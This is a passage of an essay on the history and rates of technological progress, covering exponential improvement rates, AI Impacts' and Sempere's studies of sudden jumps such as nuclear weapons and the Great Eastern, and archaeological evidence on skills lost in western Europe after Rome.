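| Solar power | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 6.7-fold |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 9.9 years | 4.1-fold |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 years | 3.1-fold |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 years | 1.9-fold |

Barry and colleagues found that yields of hybrid corn rose even more slowly, by 1.2% to 2.4% a year. Fast progress in computing is therefore weak evidence about progress in other fields. A robot needs both processors and motors, and at their respective rates, processors would improve 1,400-fold in the time motors took to become almost twice as good.

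Even for a single technology, the rate depends on the measure and the years researchers choose. Farmer and Lafond's data for DNA sequencing imply a rate of 84% a year, almost three times the figure in the table.

Basnet and Magee offer an explanation for the spread. In their model, inventors in every field draw on a common pool of ideas, and

rate of improvement = A·R/d

R is the growth rate of the pool. A measures how strongly performance responds to a design change, such as making a part smaller, and d is the number of other parts that a change to one part affects. If R is 10%, a field with A = 3 and d = 1 improves by 30% a year, and one with A = 1 and d = 3 by about 3%. Chips benefit greatly from smaller parts, and engineers can often change one part without redesigning the others. In machines that carry a lot of power, parts affect one another through heat, weight and mechanical load.

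Basnet and Magee's model offers a plausible explanation of why rates of progress differ, but it is less convincing about why progress is exponential, because they set out to build a model that would produce exponential growth. In the basic version, each idea gets about one chance per period to combine with another, so the number of new ideas is proportional to the existing stock. If inventors could try every possible pair, the number of new ideas would grow with the square of the stock, and progress would be hyperbolic.

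Researchers have directly measured improvement rates only in fields that account for less than 15% of US patents. To estimate rates for the rest, Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of the patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains. They then calculated how central each domain's patents were in the network of patent citations, a measure that had predicted improvement rates well in the 30 domains with direct measurements. Their estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for a kind of network software. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a slightly different range and reports that more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Most technologies that improve faster than chips are based on software.

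The highest figures deserve some scepticism. The fastest domain in Magee's list improved by 65% a year, so an estimate above 200% extends the formula far beyond the data behind it. Software also has few performance records to check the estimates against. And because the method assumes that every domain improves exponentially, it can show how widely the rates vary but can't test whether progress is exponential.

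### Why progress in a technology levels off

The cost of a technology can level off when only some parts of it improve. Since 1980 wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, even if turbines keep getting cheaper exponentially. A similar effect could help explain why US total factor productivity has grown linearly while many technologies have improved exponentially. As fast-improving goods become cheap, people may spend a larger share of their money on things that improve slowly.

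A particular design can also run out of possible improvements. But Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves usually describe individual products or companies and don't last in records for a whole technology. For example, Rebecca Henderson found that progress in optical photolithography, the method for printing circuits on chips, flattened only temporarily.

Computing is the best example of one design replacing another. In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) found that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate transistors, and, after 1985, every year with chips that held many transistors. Each new technology improved faster than the last, so performance per dollar grew faster than exponentially over the whole record. Farmer and Lafond therefore suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods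 of up to about fifty years.

Transistor counts have grown more steadily. Intel's 4004 processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Rubin processor has 336 billion in 2026, an average of one doubling every two years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to counts up to 2014, and all the counts for the next four years fell within the predicted range. But about seven of the 27 doublings since 1971 came from using a larger area of silicon. Rubin also has only 1.6 times as many transistors as its 2024 predecessor, short of the doubling expected from the trend. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace has taken far more research.

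The speed at which a processor carries out successive steps levelled off much earlier. Clock speeds rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004, to 3.8 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors today reach only about 6 gigahertz. Because faster chips had become too hot, manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, and graphics processors, which make thousands of calculations at once, took over much of the heaviest work. This is a case of succession, though programs whose steps must run one after another gained much less from it.

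Record airspeed followed a similar path for seventy years and then stopped rising. The official record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, or about 9% a year. Propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound, and piston-engined aircraft have since reached only about 850 km/h. Jets went much faster, and in 1976 an American SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, which is still the record fifty years later. Between 1939 and 1976 the record grew by only about 4% a year, although the average yearly gain in km/h was more than three times what it had been before 1939.

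The airspeed record stopped rising even though faster technology existed. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried into the air, had reached more than 7,200 km/h in 1967. But such speeds were expensive and had few uses. Satellites could photograph foreign territory without a pilot, so fast aircraft had a successor in photography but not in airspeed.

### Does a successor always arrive?

Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves requires a new approach to be ready each time an old one levels off. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) provides a rough test of this. In 11 series, it identifies 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21. The record for the longest bridge span plateaued for 45 years from 1937, and the record for the tallest structure for 46 years from 1963. Nobody had broken the altitude record for crewed flight,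 as AI Impacts defines it, for 53 years. Only the particle accelerator series has no plateau, though its progress slowed for 20 years.

These plateaus contradict Kurzweil's claim as a general rule. Successors often arrive, but they can take decades. If a technology improves for twenty years and then stalls for twenty, its average growth rate over the forty years is half its rate during the first twenty.

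However, AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye. It also took many of the series from its own search for sudden jumps, so they may be more uneven than those of most technologies. Some of the plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when research priorities changed. Most of the series track size, speed or power without regard to cost. Bridges can become cheaper and safer without getting longer, so a plateau in record length doesn't mean bridge-building has stopped improving.

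Kurzweil's account fits computing much better. A likely reason is that cheaper computation keeps attracting new buyers, whose spending funds the search for a successor technology, while few people will pay to fly at three times the speed of sound. The choice of computing as an example may also reflect some hindsight, since it became the standard case of exponential progress because its progress continued.

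## Systematic searches for sudden jumps

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts searched the history of technology for level jumps. They wanted to know how common jumps are and what causes them, mainly to judge how likely one is in AI. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the firing rate of guns.

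### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers first looked for examples by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. This produced about ninety suggestions. They never finished investigating around fifty of them, often because they couldn't find data.

They then had to decide what to measure. A better cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, might let a worker clean more cotton in a day, make clean cotton cheaper or injure fewer people. Any of these measures could jump without the others. The group looked for natural measures with good data and avoided ones contrived to contain a jump. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of a contrived measure, a grocery store's seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time Grace's household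 discovered that the store had the cheapest seltzer.

For each point in a record, the researchers estimated what someone who knew only the earlier points would have expected. They used straight lines for trends that didn't curve upwards and leaned towards exponentials in doubtful cases. They didn't start a new, faster trend after a single leap, but they did after two in a row. The size of a jump is then

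(progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stands at 10 and has been rising by 1 a year. People expect it to reach 11 next year, but it reaches 60. That is 50 years of progress in one year, so the jump is worth 49 years. If the record had been rising by 10% a year, people would also have expected 11, but the jump would be worth only about 18 years, because the trend would have taken that long to rise from 11 to 60. On a hyperbola that rises from 10 to 11 in that year, the jump is worth about 8 years. No jump that year could be worth more than 10 years on that hyperbola, because the curve becomes infinite ten years after it reaches 11.

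AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a century "large". The researchers also judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to mean much. Columbus's second voyage, for example, counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the earlier trend is based on only two crossings. The Eiffel Tower beat the previous height record by 131 metres. Averaged over nearly 12,000 years, that record had risen by about 1.4 centimetres a year, so the tower was more than 9,000 years early. But the record had barely moved for centuries, and AI Impacts didn't treat the tower as a clear departure from a trend.

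### Ten events worth more than a century

Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve of the 38 (32%) contained a large, clear jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. The table gives the size of each jump on both kinds of trend, calculated from AI Impacts' data.

| Event | Year | Record | Years on a linear trend | Years on an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
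| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 36,000 | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Largest ship | 1,800 | 416 |
| First Atlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 60 |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | 101 |
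| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 3.8 million | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 520 | 28 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 34 |

AI Impacts reported exponential figures for the pyramid, the ship and nuclear weapons. It reported linear figures for the rest because it thought a straight line was the better guess for their earlier records. This choice is defensible, but the list depends on it. If AI Impacts had used exponential trends for all ten events, only five would amount to more than a century of progress, and the Atlantic flight would only just qualify.

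The choice of measure matters as much. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a message of 98 words. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable was therefore a jump of two thousand years' progress if measured by the time taken to send a 140-character message, but no improvement for a long report.

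Large, clear jumps were rare. An average trend had one per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new records were jumps of this kind. But they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

The 32% is at best an upper bound on the share of technologies that ever make such a jump. People suggested these examples because they looked sudden, so the sample should contain far more jumps than a random one would. The figure also depends on how many similar measures the group took from each area. For example, Djoser's pyramid appears in three trends for the height of structures, and three other trends measure the speed of crossing the Atlantic. If areas are counted instead of trends, nine of the 21 (43%) contain a large, clear jump. However, the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. Grace came to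 think that jumps were more common than AI Impacts had believed when it called them rare, but still not that common.

### Jumps and slope changes

At a glance, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in slope, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. If this pattern is real, a jump suggests that more fast progress will follow. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

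The method probably produces part of the pattern. Suppose a record has been rising by 1 a year, speeds up to 20 a year just after one measurement, and is next measured five years later. It will then be 100 higher, and the formula will give a jump of 95 years, even though the record never jumped. With yearly data, the same history would look like a change in slope.

The rate of progress sometimes changed sharply even where the jump was small. The British jet Fairey Delta 2 was only 19 years ahead of the airspeed trend in 1956, but around that point gains went from 16 mph a year to 129. Land speed records rose by 1.8 mph a year until about the time of the first jet-propelled cars, then by 164 mph a year for a short period. Measured against the average rate over their whole history, land speed records contain no jump as large as ten years.

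### When a smooth trend crosses a threshold

Aeroplanes became faster over sixteen years, but all of that progress entered the Atlantic speed record at once, in 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a sudden jump. But the first planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

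Intercontinental missiles were bound to cause a jump of this kind. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. Grace roughly calculates that a missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to make the shortest Atlantic crossing. The fastest plane to have crossed by 1945 flew at 288 knots, so any missile that could cross would have been many times faster than the record. Grace adds that someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump.

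These cases show that a record can jump even when every technology behind it improves smoothly. They partly support both sides of the argument about AI takeoff, because the precursors existed, as Christiano would expect, but didn't show up in the record that people cared about.

### New physics

Over about a thousand years, chemists increased the power of explosives per kilogram from half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. Early nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. This is the clearest jump in the collection, because it equals thousands of years of progress at the previous rate, even if the earlier trend is treated as exponential.

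Grace lists several features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. Nuclear fission releases a different kind of energy from chemical explosives, and far more of it per kilogram. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with too little doesn't give a proportionally smaller nuclear explosion. By the time scientists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the US government spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices. With so many explanations for one event, we can't tell how much each contributed. AI Impacts also found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce a given explosion, though it considers that evidence weak.

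High-temperature superconductors are the other case. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first to be discovered, mercury in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvin, a few degrees above absolute zero. The record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that limit. It was surprising mainly because of what it was made of. A year later a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. After the discovery, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year.

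New physics doesn't usually produce a sudden jump. AI Impacts examined eight trends in basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particle accelerators, and found that they were not especially prone to sudden jumps. Accelerator energy never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

### Unusual spending and ambition

Some records jump because someone decides to pay for something that nobody had wanted before. According to the data Grace used, the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. Then the Egyptians built Djoser's pyramid, at 62.5 metres, and within about a century they had built four more record pyramids, the last of them 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Both the jump and the long gap probably had more to do with how much rulers wanted to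 spend on height than with what builders knew.

In 1918 Germany used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sending shells about 25 miles up. The gun was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The George Washington Bridge in New York resulted from both demand and a new idea. It crosses the Hudson where traffic is enormous, and its designer relied on a then unconfirmed theory that long bridge decks could be much thinner than usual.

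If this explanation is right, jumps should be most common in measures that few people are trying to maximize. The data roughly fit this prediction. Sixteen of the trends measure a feature that is incidental to a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends that come close to measuring a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day, had only two jumps in total. This supports Christiano's view that competition makes progress smoother, but six trends is a very small sample, and they came from the same biased pool of suggestions.

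### How large a jump was the *Great Eastern*?

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. A boiler explosion killed several people on its first voyage, and the owners sold it after years of losses. It then laid the second Atlantic telegraph cable, so one event on the list helped to cause another, though Grace doubts that the cable needed so large a ship.

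There is no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. These grew from 1,522 tons (an old measure of cargo capacity) in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.4% a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, which was 416 years early at the warships' average growth rate. By weight, it was 407 years early.

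But the warships had not grown at a steady rate. Their growth sped up, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fitted it well:

tonnage = (1/(c·year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. One divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line over time and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. In the notation of the growth equations, φ is 4. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by weight, and there are no longer any jumps of ten years or more among the warships themselves.

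The hyperbola is still a poor reason to call the *Great Eastern* unremarkable. In 1858 the curve was 11 years from reaching infinity, so even a ship a hundred times larger would have been only 11 years early. Almost any surprise looks ordinary against a curve that close to infinity, however well it fits the past. The curve's forecast was also wrong, since shipbuilders took about forty years to surpass the ship.

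Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the jump at 41 years, for two reasons. Sempere measured length, and a ship with six times the volume of its rivals need only be about 1.8 times as long. He also counted the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899, instead of extending the pre-1858 trend. His figure is easier to defend because it doesn't assume any shape for the trend, but nobody could have calculated it until 1899.

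Sempere also examined how long it takes to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a linear trend but 27.5 years ahead of an exponential one. The jump is smaller against the linear trend because that trend would soon have predicted negative travel times.

### Famous inventions without a clear jump

Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in American deaths or cases. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Among patients who completed treatment, penicillin doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the drug it replaced, which people had called a "magic bullet". But it was far less unpleasant to take, so more patients were likely to get treated. Not long before penicillin, doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury and by deliberately infecting patients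 with malaria.

US cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many people credit with creating the American cotton industry, and it continued on the same path afterward. AI Impacts estimates that Whitney's gin put the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but considers the data too noisy to be sure. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but they may seem sudden only because records of earlier machines are missing.

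The printing press increased the growth rate of book production in Western Europe, shortening its doubling time from 104 years to 43. The number of books exceeded the trend in the century after the invention, but not by much more than in some nearby centuries.

A jump's size in years is a poor guide to its importance. The *Great Eastern* was four centuries ahead of the trend by one measure, but it had little effect on shipping for decades. Penicillin was important even though it stayed on trend. An invention can matter a great deal because it continues a fast trend that would otherwise have stopped, or because it improves something that nobody was recording.

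### Sempere's fifty technologies

In a later study, Sempere estimated a base rate by choosing fifty technologies without looking for jumps. He took them from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, and they included aviation, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had ever made a jump. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

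Sempere guessed that a third of these 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had investigated eight of the same subjects and found large, clear jumps in three, close to a third. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, as Sempere acknowledged.

Sempere also estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. The average wait for a big jump was 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that makes such a jump at all. If about 10% of technologies do, the overall chance is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. At that rate, the chance of a large, clear jump in a particular decade is about 1%. For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to about 30%, but he said he based this on experience, not a principled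 calculation.

Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgments are looser. He often didn't specify a measure, so some of his jumps are hard to check. For example, he counted the transistor as a probable big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits practical. One critic answered that the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept improving at practically the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959. Sempere also counted aviation because of the Wright brothers, whereas in AI Impacts' data planes jumped sixteen years later. He admitted that someone interested in jumps was likely to see too many of them. The 8% to 24% range is therefore a rough guide, though probably better than the 32%.

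### Why Magee's group found no jumps

By contrast, Park and Magee (2016) write in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that no known results show "statistically reliable discontinuities in performance". They think missing data explain many apparent jumps. Magee's group at MIT fitted exponential curves to 28 technological domains, and the fastest improved at 65% a year, compounded continuously, or about 26-fold in five years. A researcher with data for only the first and last of those years could easily mistake this steady progress for a leap.

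Missing records explain some reported jumps but not most of those on AI Impacts' list. The formula for a jump's size subtracts the years since the last record, so a gap in the data doesn't create a false jump if the rate of progress stays the same. Explosives were improving so slowly before 1945 that missing records could not plausibly account for the rise from 2 to 4,500.

Most of the conflict comes from what each group counts as one technology. Ships and aeroplanes both carry people across the Atlantic, but they rely on different knowledge, so Magee's definition puts them in different domains and no series includes the step from one to the other. AI Impacts puts them in the same record because it asks how fast anyone could cross. Telegraphs, missiles and nuclear weapons also relied on different knowledge from their predecessors. Both findings can be true, because progress within one approach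 is usually smooth and a jump often happens when people switch to another.

The measures also differ. Most of Magee's are ratios, such as performance per dollar, so a bigger budget or machine doesn't automatically count as progress. Djoser's pyramid and the *Great Eastern* might not register on such a measure.

Management researchers use the word "discontinuity" in another sense. According to Park and Magee, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson applied it in 1986 to innovations that depart from the knowledge behind ordinary improvements and are so superior in price or performance that makers of the older technology can't compete, however much they refine it. Their examples came from cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. In their later account, a discontinuity ends a stable period, firms settle on a new dominant design, and small improvements follow until the next discontinuity.

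This definition is about competition between firms, and an innovation could bankrupt an established firm without being a large jump in years of progress. Other management researchers require a potential five- to tenfold gain in performance. Computer processors improve by about 36% a year and achieve a fivefold gain in four and a half years, so AI Impacts would not count an innovation of that size as a jump. For electric motors, which improve by 3.1% a year, the same gain would be worth about half a century of progress.

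Park and Magee propose looking instead for discontinuities in knowledge, using citations between patents. A patent scores highly if it combines separate lines of work and its ideas persist in later patents. When they planted such a patent in simulated citation networks, their best measure ranked it among the top three 96% to 99% of the time. It also gave high ranks to three patents for a real breakthrough, the sensor that greatly improved the reading of magnetic disks. If they are right, inventors' knowledge can change abruptly while performance keeps improving exponentially.

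### Who is surprised?

The essayist Gwern Branwen objected to the whole exercise in a comment on Sempere's list. Gwern argued that with enough archival research and hindsight, people can find some measure on which almost anything was continuous, including the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic. Gwern saw little use in a few specialists having watched a number rise if they didn't know what it would lead to. Gwern thought it better to ask whether a change was sudden for other large groups and their decision-makers, for example, whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan.

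Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. For example, he had counted radar as a jump even though engineers went through several versions of it during the Second World War, and he noted that radar had badly hurt the German submarine fleet. He added that if he had been too ready to see continuity, the true share of big jumps would be higher than 24%.

This answers the charge of bias but not Gwern's main point, which is right but limited. European shipbuilding improved gradually over centuries, but this gave the Aztecs no warning because they couldn't see it. AI Impacts' measure, by contrast, assumes an observer who has all the past data and knows which trend to follow. For such an observer, it matters a great deal whether smooth precursors exist. A government in the 1950s that followed the range of rockets could have prepared for the intercontinental missile, while one that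 followed only the fastest Atlantic crossings would have had no warning of it.

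## Techniques and knowledge lost after Rome and in other cases

People can lose techniques as well as gain them, and a search for sudden gains will miss the losses. Critics of both steady and accelerating progress most often cite western Europe after the Roman Empire. Roman rule in Britain ended around 410, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. The eastern half of the empire, which historians call Byzantium, survived until 1453.

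*The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), by the archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins, makes the best-known modern case for a steep decline. Ward-Perkins was responding to historians who describe these centuries as a gradual and mostly painless transformation. Most written sources come from the rich, so he relied on objects that ordinary people used and threw away.

### Pots, roof tiles, coins and cattle

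Pottery survives well in the ground, and archaeologists can often tell its age and origin. In an extract from *The Fall of Rome* (Oxford University Press, 2005), Ward-Perkins says that Roman potters made huge quantities of standardized, high-quality wares, which reached the poor as well as the rich. A peasant in northern Italy might eat off tableware from near Naples and store liquids in a jar from North Africa. At La Graufesenque in southern France, giant kilns fired 30,000 pots at a time, according to *The end of the world as they knew it* (Times Higher Education). In *Monte Testaccio* (2005), Ward-Perkins describes a hill in Rome, about 50 metres high, made of the remains of some 53 million oil jars. He treats these imports as exceptional because the state supported them.

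Between the fifth and seventh centuries, most of this trade disappeared from the West. Ward-Perkins reports that some potters in northern Italy still used the wheel, but that their range of jugs, plates, casseroles and mixing bowls shrank to a few basic shapes. North African potteries kept exporting until the late seventh century, but by the sixth only elite settlements were buying their goods. Extracts in Friedemann's *Ward-Perkins "The Fall of Rome"* date the return of Roman standards in central and northern Italy to perhaps the fourteenth century, about 800 years later. This is strong evidence that Italian potters lost customers and trade routes, but weak evidence that they lost knowledge, because some of them never stopped using the wheel.

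Tiled roofs also became less common after Rome. Many peasants in Roman Italy lived under tiles, which last for centuries with little upkeep, whereas even good modern thatch needs replacing about every thirty years. Tiles may not have become as common again until the fourteenth or fifteenth century. A tile-maker needs a large kiln, a lot of fuel and plenty of buyers nearby, so poverty and bad transport are enough to explain the decline.

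Britain had no coinage after the early fifth century, and copper coins for small purchases became scarcer elsewhere in the West. Barter works among neighbours who trust each other but makes trade with strangers difficult. The West had lost a state that collected taxes and paid soldiers in coin, but people there still knew how to make coins. Mints in the Frankish kingdoms, in what is now France and western Germany, still struck them in gold.

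Cattle also became smaller. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a review of the debate by the historian Bret Devereaux, gives Ward-Perkins's average heights as 115.5 cm before the Romans, 120 cm under them and 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. If the animals kept the same proportions, an early medieval cow weighed nearly a fifth less than a Roman one. The timing suggests that farmers had not forgotten how to breed large cattle. *Study reveals size of livestock were at their lowest* (2015) reports that livestock in the area it covers stayed about the same size for the first centuries after the empire and were smallest in the eighth and ninth centuries. The researcher suggests that breeding knowledge may not have vanished suddenly, and links the later decline to letting cattle forage half-wild. *Animal husbandry between the Roman times and the High Middle Ages* (2021) reports that cattle, sheep and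 pigs in Switzerland and nearby parts of France grew in the late Roman period and then shrank over several centuries.

Devereaux thinks that farming technology didn't decline at all, but that farmers used it less efficiently. A farmer who can rely on distant markets does better to specialize in whatever grows best locally and buy the rest. Without those markets, growing a little of everything is safer, but the same land and tools then produce less food and support fewer people. Archaeological surveys often find that the number of rural sites in the West fell by half or more, and by three quarters in one area outside Rome. These figures exaggerate the fall, because wooden houses and scarce pottery make later sites harder to find. But Italy didn't regain its second-century population until around 1250, according to estimates that Devereaux cites.

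Devereaux first cited skeletal data in which people became taller under the empire and much shorter in the fifth century. He later added a note about a study with a larger dataset, in which people instead became shorter as the Roman population grew and taller as it shrank. The study attributes this to diseases that spread through crowded towns and along trade routes. Devereaux suspects the sample is biased, because wealthy Romans often cremated their dead. Under either explanation, height is no longer good evidence of a fall in living standards.

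### Skills that disappeared from Britain

Britain provides the clearest examples of lost skills. Ward-Perkins (2005) reports in *A Return to Prehistory?* that potters all over Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, and that nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years. Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick. Ward-Perkins accepts that the change in building could partly reflect taste, because such buildings were a Roman way of displaying status. Taste is a much less likely reason to give up the potter's wheel, which makes better pots faster. He suggests that too few customers remained to support any specialist potters, though he admits that this is hard to believe.

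By these measures, Britain fell below the level it had reached before the Roman conquest of AD 43, when it had regional pottery industries, silver coins and a trade in wine from Gaul (roughly modern France). Comparable industries and trade returned only around 700. However, some craftsmen were as skilled as ever. The burial of an early seventh-century ruler at Sutton Hoo in eastern England contained superb gold jewellery made in Britain. It also held a plain wheel-made pottery bottle, probably a prized import, which would have been unremarkable in a Roman peasant's house.

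Some skills that had vanished from much of Britain survived in Gaul, and the English recovered them by bringing in craftsmen from there. The monk Bede records that Benedict Biscop, who founded Bede's monastery, went to Gaul in the 670s for masons who could build a stone church in the Roman manner. Benedict later sent for glassmakers, who taught the English their craft.

### Lead in ice and peat

Lead pollution provides a continuous record of smelting. Roman smelters heated lead ore to extract silver for coins, and the wind carried some of the lead to Greenland, where it settled on the ice. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 21,000 measurements, whereas an earlier record relied on 18 samples. It uses a model of winds to estimate European emissions from the lead in the ice,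 though the conversion could be wrong by a factor of two.

Emissions in the first two centuries of the empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They fell sharply when a plague, probably smallpox, struck in 165. They were lowest in the third century and did not recover substantially until around 750. The decline began about three centuries before the last western emperor lost power.

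These figures show lower output in one industry. They are a poor guide to the whole economy, and an even worse guide to knowledge, because they depend heavily on the amount of new silver the state used for coins. In the third century, emperors cut the silver in their main coin to under 4%. Other measures recovered in the fourth century, when lead emissions were still low. Devereaux reports that the number of shipwrecks with stone cargoes held steady until about 400.

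*Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) tracks lead from mining in peat from 19 European sites. Lead from different ores has a different mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. The paper's index of lead from mining is the average number of known ore sources that match each peat sample.

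| Period | Index |
|---|---|
| Iron Age (800–50 BC) | 51 |
| Early Roman (50 BC–AD 250) | 122 |
| Late Roman (250–500) | 63 |
| Early Middle Ages (500–1000) | 42 |
| High Middle Ages (1000–1300) | 91 |
| Late Middle Ages (1300–1500) | 130 |

The index has a value of only 28 for the period since 1950, because modern pollution mixes lead from so many places that it no longer matches particular European ores. It therefore does not measure tonnes of lead, but it does give some indication of where the lead came from. Most of the main Roman sources, including the Rhineland, Britain and southern France, remained prominent in the early Middle Ages. Miners therefore seem to have kept working familiar ores on a smaller scale, which required knowing how to smelt them.

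### Evidence of continuity and growth

The eastern half of the empire prospered while the West declined. From Greece to Egypt, people in the fifth and early sixth centuries built stone houses and churches, opened new potteries and used plenty of new coins. In 537, builders in Constantinople finished the church of Hagia Sophia, which had a dome about 31 metres wide. Prosperity around the Aegean ended abruptly around 600, but in the Levant it lasted into the eighth century.

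By then the Islamic world was becoming a new centre of learning. Scholars in Baghdad translated Euclid, Galen and Ptolemy into Arabic and greatly extended their work. Around 820, al-Khwarizmi wrote the book that gave algebra its name. Papermaking also arrived from China. Western Europeans recovered much Greek science in the twelfth century by translating Arabic books into Latin.

Westerners also made progress of their own. The Romans had watermills, but medieval Europeans built far more of them. The Domesday Book, a survey of England from 1086, lists about 6,000. The heavy plough, which turns over wet clay soil instead of scratching it, had spread through much of northern Europe by about 1000. It let farmers use some of the region's most fertile land, which Roman ploughs had handled badly. A northern farmer in 1000 might therefore have had worse pots than a Roman one but better farming equipment.

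Sediment from northern England suggests that metalworking there grew soon after Roman rule ended. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) examines an old river channel 500 metres from Aldborough, a Roman town in Yorkshire where people worked iron and lead. Iron pollution fell only slightly in the early to mid-fifth century, then rose until the middle of the sixth. It dropped sharply between about 550 and 600, possibly because of plague, and recovered in the early seventh century. Around 900, it was more than twice as high as at any time in the later Middle Ages or early modern period. Other traces suggest that metalworkers kept using coal and choosing ores as the Romans had.

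The dates are uncertain. The researchers sampled every two centimetres, so each sample covers about thirty years on average. Before 1100, the margin of error is so wide that they trust only trends lasting several decades. If the early dates were a century too late, part of the growth would have happened in the Roman period. Lead pollution was also low by the late fourth century, and it rose only a little afterwards.

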